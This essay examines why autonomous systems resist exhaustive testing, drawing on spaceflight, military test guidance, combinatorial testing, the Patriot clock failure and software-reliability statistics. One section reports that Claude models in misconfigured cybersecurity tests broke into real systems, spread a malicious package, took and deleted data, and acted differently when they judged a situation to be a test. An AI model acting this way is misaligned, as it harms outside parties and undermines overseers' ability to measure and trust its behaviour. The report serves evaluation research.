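# Trusting autonomous systems that cannot be fully tested

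## The argument and the systems it concerns

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions toward a goal, in situations its designers did not list in advance. A space probe near Jupiter may have to be autonomous because its radio signal takes more than half an hour to reach Earth and the reply takes as long again. If a fault occurs, the software may have to act before controllers can help. The same can happen on a combat aircraft with no pilot on board when the enemy jams its radio link or the fight moves too fast for a remote operator to follow.

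Engineers mostly rely on testing to find out whether a machine is fit for use. Autonomous software can meet far more situations than anyone could test. Since at least 2010, people in and around the US military have argued that trust in it must therefore rest on something besides test results, though every step of this argument is disputed.

### From timed commands to goals

All spacecraft run by themselves to some extent, even under the traditional method of control. *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, by Freed, Bonasso and colleagues, uses the example of a change of attitude, the direction a spacecraft points. In the traditional method, controllers on Earth work out the manoeuvre beforehand and send up a list of timed commands: on day 13, switch thruster A on at 12:05 and 27.2 seconds, then switch it off at 29.5 seconds. The onboard computer carries out the list without checking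 whether the 2.3-second burn is still needed or whether the craft has drifted since someone wrote the list. If conditions differ from the prediction, the craft abandons the sequence, drops into a nearly inactive "safe" state and waits for new instructions.

A goal-based command states the intended result and leaves out the actions. For the same manoeuvre, it might read "while camera 1 is photographing target T, hold the attitude that target T requires." The onboard controller works out the actions needed. It corrects any drift, and fires nothing if an earlier manoeuvre already left the craft pointing the right way. Timed lists work well enough for a probe coasting between planets, where celestial mechanics accounts for most changes, but badly around people, complicated machinery or changeable natural surroundings, where nobody can predict conditions to the second.

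This flexibility means that the same command can produce a different sequence of thruster firings in each relevantly different set of circumstances. A tester can run a timed list in a simulator exactly as it will be transmitted, and the main alternative to the simulated outcome is the safe state. With a goal, the firings depend on where the craft was pointing at the start, which other goals it is pursuing, which parts have failed and when each piece of information arrives.

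The way engineers build such controllers adds to the difficulty. Freed and colleagues describe two parts: a general-purpose engine that plans, schedules and diagnoses faults, and a body of knowledge about the particular spacecraft and mission. A mistake in either can lead to a wrong action, and a mistake in the knowledge may stay hidden until the controller needs that piece of it. The software also runs many tasks at once, and the result can depend on which finishes first. Faults that appear only under particular timings are hard to find with ordinary testing.

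A controller made entirely of hand-written rules can also have this problem. Machine learning, in which software acquires its behaviour from data, makes it worse.

### What testers and certifiers check

A specification is a precise statement of what the software must and must not do. Verification checks that a system meets its specification. Validation checks that the system does what its users need in its real setting. According to the glossary of the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), validation should use the most realistic environment achievable. A system can pass verification but fail validation. For example, if the specification for the pointing controller gives a tolerance for the attitude but doesn't forbid turning the camera toward the Sun, software could meet the specification and still ruin the camera.

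The fourth is certification, which Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, define as a comprehensive evaluation against an existing norm or standard. Certification of an aircraft ends when an authority accepts that the aircraft is safe enough for a stated use.

Certifiers have never been able to test every combination of failures, even in conventional aircraft, so they use several other safeguards. Engineers test each software component in isolation, then test the interactions later in the whole system. Components get more testing if their failure could do more harm. Strict rules also keep the code simple. The rules for the Joint Strike Fighter, an American combat aircraft, forbid recursion (a routine that calls itself) and require programmers to give every variable a meaningful value as soon as they create it. Lyons and colleagues also read current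 safety standards as implying that safety-critical software must be deterministic, so that the same input always yields the same output. An adaptive controller fits badly with that requirement because it changes its own parameters in response to the conditions it encounters.

Civil airworthiness certification also depends heavily on a human pilot, on board or at a remote station, to deal with whatever arises in untested conditions. The authorities were therefore approving software and a person together, and the person compensated for the limits of the tests. Without the person, that protection is lost. The Department of Defense guidebook describes the consequence as a transfer of safety responsibility from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester.

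### Where the argument was made

The best-known early statement of the argument is in the U.S. Air Force's *Technology Horizons* (2010), a study of which technologies the service should fund over the following two decades. Werner Dahm, then the Air Force's chief scientist, led the study, and its conclusions were his rather than official policy. His main finding was that far greater use of autonomy would save on personnel, the largest of the operating costs the study considered, and would let the Air Force act faster than opponents who plan at human speed. The obstacle was the lack of any method for establishing "certifiable trust in autonomy". Highly adaptive systems can receive so many possible inputs that testers can try only an "insignificantly small fraction" of them. Dahm concluded that nobody could verify such systems with the methods of 2010, and so they could not be certified for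 any but fairly trivial uses.

Dahm put it more plainly to an audience in Ohio that August, calling a highly adaptable autonomous system "essentially a near infinite system" that nobody could verify in the way the Air Force historically had (Mayer, 2010, *Chief Scientist describes future technology*). Taken literally, the phrase is loose, since a digital computer has a finite number of internal states, but there are far more of them than any possible budget could cover in testing.

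Two further points in the U.S. Air Force study still shape the debate. The first is that building an autonomous system is much easier than verifying one, so an opponent who does not care about certification can field systems that the United States holds back. Dahm thought this a real military disadvantage. The second is a research target. By 2017, researchers were to demonstrate software that could take over some or all of the battle management, deployment planning and logistics in a mock-up of an air operations centre, fed with recorded data. They were also to produce methods for estimating a level of confidence, short of certainty, in such a system across its whole range of states.

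Two years later, a panel of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense raised the same problem but had the opposite complaint, that the armed forces were using autonomy too little. In the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the panel partly blamed commanders and operators who did not trust the machines to work as intended in all situations. It also explained why the usual tests did little to reassure them. A traditional test repeats a planned scenario, measures the response and compares it with a written requirement. But an autonomous vehicle may reach its goal by an unscripted route, and the tester then has to judge whether the decision was a good one without an expected answer to compare it to. Safety rules at the test ranges also made this unscripted behaviour, which most needed watching, hard to observe. When a vehicle left its scripted path, range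 staff often ended the test, and in many cases the termination system damaged or destroyed the vehicle.

The Defense Science Board panel also reported that no unmanned autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before American forces received it, because the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had brought prototypes into service first. This complicates Dahm's worry about unscrupulous opponents, since it suggests that urgency can override a testing regime anywhere. The comparison is not exact, because most of these systems were remotely piloted craft with little autonomy. In 2016 the Defense Science Board again called for action to build trust in autonomy.

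The Pentagon's September 2025 guidebook is more practical and is written mainly for the government teams who test military machines during development. It covers systems that act physically on land, in water, in the air or in space, whether they use machine learning or complex hand-written rules. It excludes simple automatic devices and software that only advises people. According to the guidebook, the conditions such a system could meet may form billions to trillions of combinations. It states that no single test method can produce enough evidence, and it advises testers to combine simulation, mathematical analysis, live trials and monitoring during operation into one argument about the system. It does not promise that this combination will be enough. Eight years after Dahm's target date, the Department of Defense still listed test coverage as a challenge.

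For weapons, the guidebook cites a binding policy, DoD Directive 3000.09, which requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The directive also requires realistic testing, including analysis of unanticipated behaviour, and further tests when changes to the weapon or its surroundings make them necessary.

### The argument, step by step

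The reasoning common to these sources, filled out where they leave steps unstated, runs as follows.

1. Tests cover a tiny part of the state space, which is the set of all combinations of inputs, stored data and surroundings in which the software may have to act.
2. Missions differ from tests.
3. Where the stakes are high, the acceptable failure rate is so low that trials cannot demonstrate it in the time available.
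4. People often cannot step in when the system goes wrong.

Therefore reliance on such a system must rest on more than test results, or people must withhold it.

The first premise gets the most attention, but it proves little on its own. A pollster can get a useful answer from a thousand voters out of many millions because the sample resembles the electorate and an error of a few points is tolerable. Under the second and third premises, a tester has neither advantage. If missions differ from tests, the tests are not a representative sample. If the acceptable failure rate is very low, a rough estimate is no use, and the rarer the failure, the longer testers must run the system to show that it is rare.

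How strongly each premise applies depends on the machine. For a deep-space probe, the main problem is a shortage of trials. Freed and colleagues consider airliner-style flight testing infeasible for space systems, and a custom-built controller may first fly on the mission that depends on it. A combat aircraft can fly from a test range as often as the budget allows, but an enemy has every reason to look for situations that the testers missed. The stakes also differ, since losing a probe wastes money and years of scientific work, while a weapon's error can kill the wrong people. The argument has little force for a machine whose failures do little harm, because its owner can learn how it behaves by using it.

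The fourth premise explains why the problem did not stop civil aviation long ago. Airliner software also enters service with undiscovered flaws, but these rarely end in disaster because the aircraft have large safety margins, skilled pilots can take over immediately, and a flight can be abandoned with little loss. Tests of airliner software therefore never had to be complete, only good enough for an aircraft with these safeguards.

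One objection to the premise is that human help never disappears entirely. The Defense Science Board panel insisted that human operators supervise all autonomous systems at some level. This is true in the sense that somebody sets the goals and limits, but setting a limit in advance is different from catching an error before it does damage. A stronger objection is that a machine in difficulty can sometimes stop and wait, as spacecraft on timed sequences have always done. It cannot do so safely halfway through a landing or under fire. The premise therefore holds for certain phases of a mission more than for whole missions, and "often" is about the strongest word that can be justified.

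The conclusion still leaves a role for testing. Lyons and colleagues say that existing requirements for verification and certification still apply, and they cite a 2014 National Research Council report that called these "necessary but not sufficient" for trust in adaptive systems. The conclusion does not settle what the additional grounds for trust should be, or how much of them would be enough.

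Both conclusions have defenders. Lyons and colleagues want to supplement tests with evidence about how a system reasons and what it is trying to do, and the Pentagon's testers want to combine many kinds of evidence in one argument. On the other side were the NASA mission managers described by Freed and colleagues, most of whom considered such software and declined to fly it. Even the well-known exception, the Remote Agent experiment, was limited. Its designers meant it to run the Deep Space One probe for the entire mission, but it got partial control for two weeks in a non-critical period. Freed and colleagues found the managers' caution easy to understand. They also thought that a long history of use was perhaps the best single source of trust in complex software, and software cannot build that history if it is never flown.

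## Why tests cover so little of what a mission can bring

A manager who hesitates to fly software without a track record could ask for more tests, but autonomous software can encounter far more situations than tests can cover.

### Counting the cases

Suppose that twenty factors affect what an autonomous vehicle ought to do, and that a tester divides each into ten levels, such as ten bands of visibility from thick fog to clear air. Two factors make 100 combinations, three make 1,000, and all twenty make 10²⁰. A computer that simulated a million combinations a second would need about three million years to run them all. A trillion simulations would cover one combination in a hundred million.

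Twenty factors is a modest number, since the Department of Defense guidebook lists ten for weather alone, including wind, humidity and the angle of the sun, about eight for terrain, and more for bystanders, friendly forces and the enemy. The guidebook's estimate of billions to trillions of combinations is probably low, because nine to twelve factors with ten levels each would produce that many.

The count also covers only single scenes. Software with a memory may respond to the same scene differently depending on what came before, and there are already 10⁴⁰ possible sequences of two scenes. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a study for the Pentagon, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) considered combinations of current inputs, memory contents, missions and possible courses of action. They concluded that nobody could ever test even a representative sample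 of these combinations. If the software keeps learning after delivery, even predicting which states it might reach is hard.

These figures are rough because they depend on which factors and levels the tester chooses. They also include many combinations that cannot occur, such as fresh snow at 40 degrees, and many that make no difference to what the vehicle should do.

### Grouping the cases

Even with ordinary software, testers group cases that should behave alike and test a few from each group rather than run every case. This works well for anti-lock brakes, which Sparrow and colleagues give as an example of autonomy that poses no new problem for testers. The system compares a reading from one easily understood sensor with a threshold, so testers can concentrate on readings just above and below that threshold.

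Combinatorial testing extends the idea to many factors at once. According to *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep-learning systems, the method assumes that most failures need only a few factors to interact. For example, a fault might appear whenever fog coincides with a low sun, regardless of the other eighteen factors. If so, a tester can skip most of the 10²⁰ cases and run only enough tests for every pair of levels to occur together at least once, which is called pairwise testing.

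Covering every pair of sensor values takes far fewer tests than covering every combination of all the sensors' values. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, 2008) points out that 180 tests can cover every pair for 20 sensors with ten possible values each. The sensors form 190 pairs, each with 100 possible pairs of values, so there are 19,000 pairs of values to cover. But each test sets all 20 sensors and therefore covers 190 of them at once.

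Covering larger combinations of variables takes many more tests, but adding variables takes relatively few. With 20 variables of five values each, Kuhn and colleagues needed 444 tests to cover every combination of values for any three variables, and 3,019 for any four. Adding ten more variables multiplied the total number of cases by almost ten million but raised the number of four-way tests only to 3,749. This is a serious answer to the counting argument, because it shows that the size of a state space does not by itself make testing futile.

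Some evidence also supports the assumption behind the method. In a NASA database application, a single value was enough to trigger 67% of the failures. Pairs brought the total to 93% and combinations of three to 98%. The percentages rose similarly for medical devices, a web browser and a web server, and combinations of at most four to six values accounted for every failure studied. Kuhn and colleagues also tried the method on a module of the system that warns pilots of a possible collision with another aircraft, using 41 versions in which other researchers had planted faults. Pairwise tests found 53% of the faults, and tests of combinations of up to five values found them all.

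But that module was small. It had twelve inputs, seven of them yes-or-no values, which makes 460,800 possible cases. The 17,000 tests that covered combinations of up to six values ran in a few minutes, so at the same speed a tester could have run every case in an afternoon. Kuhn and colleagues claimed only to have shown that the method was feasible for small and medium-sized modules.

They also named two general difficulties. The first is that someone has to know the correct output for every test. For the collision module, they used a model checker, a program that explores every state of a mathematical model, to derive the correct outputs from a formal specification. A vehicle that may reach its goal by an unscripted route usually has no correct output defined in advance. The second is that most software takes in continuous quantities, such as distance or brightness, which the tester must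 first divide into levels.

Dividing inputs into levels is especially risky with decision software, because testing one value per level assumes that the system behaves in much the same way across that level. This is reasonable for the bending of a wing, which changes smoothly with airspeed over most of its range, but decisions change in jumps. A planner choosing between a route to the left of a hill and one to the right must switch from one to the other somewhere, even though the inputs on either side of the switch are almost identical. In software that combines many inputs through long chains of calculation, these switching points can lie almost anywhere. Sparrow and colleagues argue that the state space is therefore too complex, as well as too large, for standard statistical test designs to guarantee adequate coverage.

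In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how much a grouped set of tests can miss in models that answer questions about photographs. For each of 1,500 questions, they degraded the photograph in five ways, such as blurring it, and the wording in five ways, such as adding typing errors, with each change at four strengths. Each question therefore had 40 tests that changed either the photograph or the wording, and 400 that changed both.

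Two of the models, both from the Qwen family, answered some questions correctly in the original form and under all 40 single changes. They still got 26–29% of these questions wrong under at least one combination of changes. Each error appeared under only a few combinations, so the models failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on these questions, and an average score would have hidden the weakness. About 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang ran the same inputs again.

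The harshest tests did not reliably find the problem. The model correctly answered "black" to one question under all 25 pairings of the changes at full strength, but answered "brown" when the mildest blur was combined with a fairly mild garbling of letters. Of the questions that passed all the single changes and all the full-strength pairings, 11–14% failed under another combination. A pairwise set of 25 tests found only 53–57% of the vulnerable questions. Wan and Wang found about 80% by choosing the 25 tests according to where other models had failed. They could do this only because they had already run other models through all 400 combinations, and nobody can run every combination of twenty factors.

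These were fairly small models doing a task very different from steering a vehicle, so the percentages probably won't apply there. But the study shows that software can pass at both ends of a range and fail in the middle, and a test plan based on groups will tend to miss such failures.

The Department of Defense recommends searching for the jumps with tools that use the results of earlier simulations to choose the next ones, concentrating on regions where the output varies sharply. This makes far better use of a trillion runs than spreading them evenly. Sparrow and colleagues also regard efficient search as a key to the problem, but say it may not be enough. The search also depends on the simulation's accuracy, since a jump in the simulator may be somewhere else in reality.

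### More simulations or more realistic ones

A computer can simulate a million cases a second only if each case is very simple. If the simulation runs in real time, a one-hour mission takes an hour, and a thousand computers working day and night would complete about nine million missions a year. A trillion missions would take them more than 100,000 years.

The main attraction of simulation is that it can run faster than real time, but the actual decision software sometimes limits the speed. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, engineers may have optimised that software to run only in real time, and speeding it up can make the results unrealistic. Simulating rough terrain, collisions and other moving vehicles also takes more computation.

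Engineers can speed up a simulation by leaving things out. For example, they might skip the camera images and give the software a list of objects and their positions. They can then run many more missions, but the tests no longer show whether the software would have recognised the objects. When a simulation fails to reproduce the uncertainties and interactions of the real world, the guidebook calls the mismatch a "reality gap". It advises engineers to decide first what they need to learn from the simulation, then start with simple models and add detail where needed.

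In practice this suggests running crude simulations in bulk, detailed ones for the cases that look suspicious, and live trials for a handful. The arrangement is sensible, but it misses faults that depend on details the crude simulations lack, because the cases that would reveal them look harmless and nobody tests them further.

Engineers must also compare a simulator with real trials before relying on it. Those trials are most expensive and dangerous in the conditions that testers would most like to simulate, such as storms, collisions and enemy fire. For a probe to a little-known moon, some of the data needed to check the simulator cannot be collected until the probe arrives.

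Some conditions are missing from simulators because nobody thought of them. In *Autonomics*, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) ask whether a robot that parks cars would notice a child left in the car or a pet asleep underneath it. A simulator can test this only if somebody included the child or the pet. Harel and colleagues expect the next generation of autonomous systems to meet many conditions that their designers could not have predicted, and faster computers don't help with those. *Autonomics* lists faithful simulation among the challenges that still lack a satisfactory solution.

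### When the mission differs from the tests

The size of the state space would matter much less if testers could draw a random sample of the cases a mission will bring, as a pollster does with voters. To do this they need the operational profile, which is how often each kind of situation arises in actual use. Sparrow and colleagues think the profile of an autonomous system is likely to be unknown, even without an adversary.

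An invented example shows how much a wrong profile can matter. A vehicle makes a serious error on one daytime trip in 1,000 and on one night trip in 10. If 99% of the test trips take place by day, testers see about one error in 500 trips. If half of the mission's trips turn out to be at night, the same software makes about one error in 20 trips, which is 25 times the rate seen in testing.

Military users deliberately change how and where they use a system. The Department of Defense guidebook cites the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. The crew supply the judgement that the new use requires. An autonomous aircraft that navigates by satellite might be moved from a minor conflict to a major one in which the enemy blocks the satellite signals. It would have to cope on its own, and the tests from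 its original role might not cover the new conditions.

On long missions the machine itself changes. Dust collects on a lens, a motor weakens, a sensor begins to read slightly high, and so the software receives inputs it never received when the parts were new. Small errors in stored values can build up over weeks of continuous running. Engineers also send updates, which make the program somewhat different from the one tested earlier.

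If the software keeps learning in use, it changes without an update. In the Department of Defense's example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces. Testers would need to find out how the vehicle now behaves on other brown terrain, and the change may be barely perceptible. Such a system can also lose its training for rare but important situations because its everyday work never includes them.

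Even without further learning, learned components have trouble with unfamiliar data. Sparrow and colleagues describe an image classifier whose training pictures of cats show only house cats and tigers. It will probably do badly with cougars, even though its design and code contain no errors. The usual check, testing on data held back from training, does not expose the gap if that data also contains no cougars. Developers also often have only a few examples of rare events and use them repeatedly, so the test sets come to resemble one another and success on them means less than it seems to.

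In combat, the enemy chooses some of the inputs. A fault that affects one case in a hundred million might never matter if cases came up at random, but an enemy who finds that case can produce it repeatedly. The same case may also make every copy of the machine fail, whereas human crews tend to make different mistakes. Sparrow and colleagues note that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, perhaps at the same time.

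An attacker can make do with one serious weakness, while the defenders have to find and fix them all. The defenders do have an advantage in the search, because they have the software and can attack it in simulation before an enemy does. The enemy has to search the same enormous space, usually without access to the software, but can also study machines in action or capture one.

*Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (Tate, 2019) names four kinds of attack: denying the system information, misleading it, taking control of it and threatening it with physical harm. Tate considers it impossible to test a system against all possible attacks. He adds that for establishing dependability, the environment "might as well be an adversary", since a complex setting can also deprive a system of information or mislead it. Fog, for example, can hide a target, as jamming can. The comparison goes a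 little too far, because an adversary, unlike the environment, can look for a weakness and return to exploit it.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot missile battery was defending the air base there, but it never engaged the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the official inquiry by Congress's investigative agency, the General Accounting Office, traced the failure to a tiny error in how the computer handled time.

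The Patriot's designers expected it to operate in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and to stay in one place for only a few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf, the batteries mostly stayed in fixed positions and ran for long periods. The Patriot had never been used against Scuds before, and they flew at about 3,750 miles per hour.

When the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer calculated where the object should appear next and examined only that patch of sky, called the range gate. If the object was there, the system confirmed it as a Scud. The calculation used the object's speed and the time of the last radar detection, so an error in the time moved the gate to the wrong place.

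The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no exact form in binary, just as a third has none in decimals, so the computer cut the endless string of digits short to fit a 24-bit register. The stored value was too small by about 0.000000095, according to *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*, so the computed time lost about a ten-millionth of a second per tick. Over 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the loss grows to about a third of a second.

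The inquiry's figures for the error and the resulting shift of the range gate are below, with the number of ticks added.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock ticks | Error in time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,000 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 288,000 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 720,000 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 3,600,000 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50% or more, which happened after about 20 hours of running. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours. The distances in the table imply a target moving at 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives for a Scud, the final shift would be about 575 metres. At either speed, the error was about five times what the system could tolerate.

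*Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Skeel, July 1992) explains why the clock error affected tracking. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the clock's absolute reading. If both times come from the same slow clock, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of the error. Skeel learned that programmers had adapted the software for fast ballistic missiles, in part by adding a more accurate routine for converting the time. The program needed this routine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The computer was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so a flaw that had done little harm before the update now left the whole accumulated error in the result.

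On 11 February the Army received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20% after eight hours of running. Officials thought such long use was unusual and assumed that other crews did not run their systems for so long. They still released a correction on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could cause a shift, without saying how many hours that meant. Restarting the computer, which took at most a minute and a half, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

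American commanders had also chosen not to attach data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The Israelis did attach them, and that is how the fault was discovered. So the Army knew least about how the American batteries performed at the point when their use had moved furthest from the original design.

The fault behind this failure grew steadily with a single factor, the running time, so a test lasting a day or two would probably have exposed it. The Army ran an endurance test afterwards. The size of the state space is therefore not to blame. The case supports the second premise, because officials were wrong about how crews used the Patriot and the warning did not change their view enough. Even an accurate clock might not have saved the barracks, since Skeel mentioned serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

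### A test that reached real systems

Testers can also be wrong about the test itself. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published an assessment of four incidents during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model received a fictional scenario and had to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The instructions stated that the model was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment, which an outside partner had built, left the internet accessible.

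The models got into real systems. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. An internal research model also broke into an outside system, but stopped once it identified the surroundings as real in its reasoning.

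Anthropic's explanation changed over the summer. Its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), appeared on 30 July, before the company had found the Opus 4.6 incident. At that point Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly described the internet as simulated. By September it had concluded that it had inferred too much about the models' beliefs from what they wrote. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with edited evidence. Stronger signs that the surroundings were real made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and a biased reading of evidence.

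Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed how severe the problem was. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems, though none of these features is unusual on its own. Anthropic also suggests that training may have contributed, since much of it takes place in simulations. A model might learn there to treat its surroundings as simulated whenever it is unsure, which is usually correct in training but was wrong here.

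These incidents involved seven runs, and a scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. The models had been told to attack something, and they ran without the safeguards that accompany the released versions. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use and that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. However, testers do not always isolate the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute in August, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it still took unauthorised actions.

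Anthropic has since added simulated versions of the situation to its tests. Over 150 runs of one of them, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The figures are hard to interpret, partly because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. A deeper difficulty is that, in every harmful run, the model's reasoning correctly treated the situation as fake in some way. A simple controller that turns a spacecraft computes the same thruster firings from the same readings, whether they come from a simulator or from space, but a language model's actions can depend on signs that it is being tested, so a simulated test may alter the behaviour it is supposed to measure. For this reason, Anthropic is cautious about how far the improvement in its newer models extends to the real world.

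## How much testing a reliability claim needs

If testers knew the operational profile exactly and the software behaved the same in tests as on a mission, an hour of testing would be as informative as an hour of real use. The testers would still need between a few weeks and hundreds of thousands of years of testing, depending mostly on how rare failures have to be.

### Why software fails at a rate

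Software does not wear out the way a bearing does. A program that gives the wrong output for an input will normally do so every time until someone corrects the fault. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) accept that a program is therefore either correct or incorrect, and that in this sense it is meaningless to speak of its reliability.

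The uncertainty comes from the inputs. A vehicle might always steer wrongly when fog coincides with a low sun, but nobody can say when those conditions will next occur. If they occur at random on one trip in 500, the vehicle fails on about one trip in 500. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, argues that engineers therefore need probabilities for software just as they do for hardware. Because failures depend on the inputs, a failure rate describes a program in a particular use. Littlewood knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability under one pattern of use from tests under another.

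Butler and Finelli give a formula for the chance that a program runs for t hours without a failure. If the program handles K inputs an hour and each input has a chance p of triggering a fault, the chance of no failure is (1 − p)ᴷᵗ. For small p this is very close to e⁻ʳᵗ, where r = Kp is the failure rate per hour. The formula assumes that p stays constant. If p changes during a mission, as it did when the Patriot's clock drifted, testers have to measure it at each stage, which takes even more testing.

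### How long a test without failures has to be

If a system fails at a rate of r per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e⁻ʳᵗ. This falls to 5% when rt equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. A system that fails at rate r or more often would therefore get through a test of 3/r hours without failing at most one time in twenty. Statisticians say that passing such a test supports a failure rate below r with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the test has to last about 4.6/r hours.

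To support a claim that a system fails less than once in 10,000 hours (r = 10⁻⁴), testers need 30,000 hours of testing without a failure. One copy of the system would take almost three and a half years, but testers can add up the hours from several copies, so ten could finish in 125 days. For r = 10⁻⁹, testers need three billion hours, which would take one copy about 340,000 years and ten copies about 34,000.

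Dividing the hours among too many copies makes each run too short to reveal some faults. Three thousand copies running for ten hours each would also supply 30,000 hours, but none would run long enough to reveal the Patriot's clock fault, which stopped the system from tracking Scuds after about 20 hours of operation.

A test of this length also rejects many good systems. A system with half the permitted failure rate would still fail the test nearly four times in five. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system must fail about 28 times less often than the permitted rate. If a system fails once and the testers leave the program unchanged, they need about 4.7/r hours of testing in total to make the same claim.

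Civil aviation requires a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for flight-critical software because airliners fly so much. A fleet that flies ten million hours a year would have one such failure a century at that rate, but a thousand a year at 10⁻⁴.

Butler and Finelli considered a requirement ten times stricter, at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would fail once every ten billion hours on average. They calculated how long testers would expect to wait for one failure.

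| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure (years) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 |
| 10 | 114,155 |
| 100 | 11,415 |
| 10,000 | 114 |

They thought that the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

Running tests faster than real time solves the problem for some slow systems, because they receive few inputs per mission and testers can run many missions quickly. Suppose each test takes a tenth of a second. By Butler and Finelli's formula, a program that handles ten inputs a second in use needs 1.14 million years of testing, but one that handles one input an hour needs 32 years, and one that handles one input a day needs only 16 months. A flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second, and real-time software usually uses all the available computing power, which leaves little room to speed it up. Testers must also check every answer, which often takes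 longer than producing it.

### Finding and correcting faults

Testers correct the faults they find, which usually makes the program more reliable. Reliability growth models extrapolate this trend statistically, so engineers can estimate the latest version's reliability without testing it for long.

Butler and Finelli tried one such model on data from six programs that Nagel and Skrivan had tested and corrected. In program A1, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.077% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve in which each correction divides the failure rate by about four. If the program handles ten inputs a second, its chance of failure per input must be at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ to meet the requirement for the ten-hour flight. The curve reaches that level after 23 corrections.

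But testers can correct the 23rd fault only after it has caused a failure. By that stage, it would affect only about one input in 10¹⁴, so at a tenth of a second per input, the expected wait for that fault alone is 340,000 years. (The 3/r bound gave the same number for a different requirement by coincidence.) For the other five programs, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Even these figures are probably optimistic. Each of the last three corrections to A1 cut its failure rate by less than half, and the rate measured after the sixth correction was about three times the value on the curve.

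Littlewood found diminishing returns from testing in every set of failure data his research centre analysed. In one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 seconds after 40 failures to 1,054 seconds after 130. That is less than a fourfold improvement for almost twelve times as much testing. Testing tends to remove the frequent faults first, leaving the rare ones. In data on large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years of running.

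Littlewood's more serious objection to using growth models for safety-critical software was that a correction can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, which most of the models assume never happens. It happened with the Patriot, when a software update made an old flaw dangerous. The cautious course is to treat the corrected program as a new one and count only the failure-free hours since the last change. The 3/r bound then applies again after every update.

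### Several versions of one program

Engineers protect aircraft against broken hardware by installing spare components. Running identical copies of a program doesn't protect against a programming mistake, because every copy contains it. Engineers can instead have separate teams write different versions from the same specification, run them together and take a majority vote of their outputs.

If the versions failed independently, this would make very strong claims possible. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a million. At least two of them would fail together on about three inputs in a trillion, so a system handling one input a second would fail about once in 100 million hours. Testers could establish the one-in-a-million figures in about five weeks and calculate the system's failure rate from them.

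In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of the inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence with 99% confidence. The experiment started a debate about its credibility, but Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed the result.

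Separately written versions of a program tend to fail on the same inputs, partly because programmers tend to make similar mistakes. Littlewood points out that some inputs are also harder than others, which makes versions fail together even if the teams have nothing in common. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on a tenth of the hard ones, chosen at random, and on none of the easy ones. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million, but they actually do so on one in 10,000.

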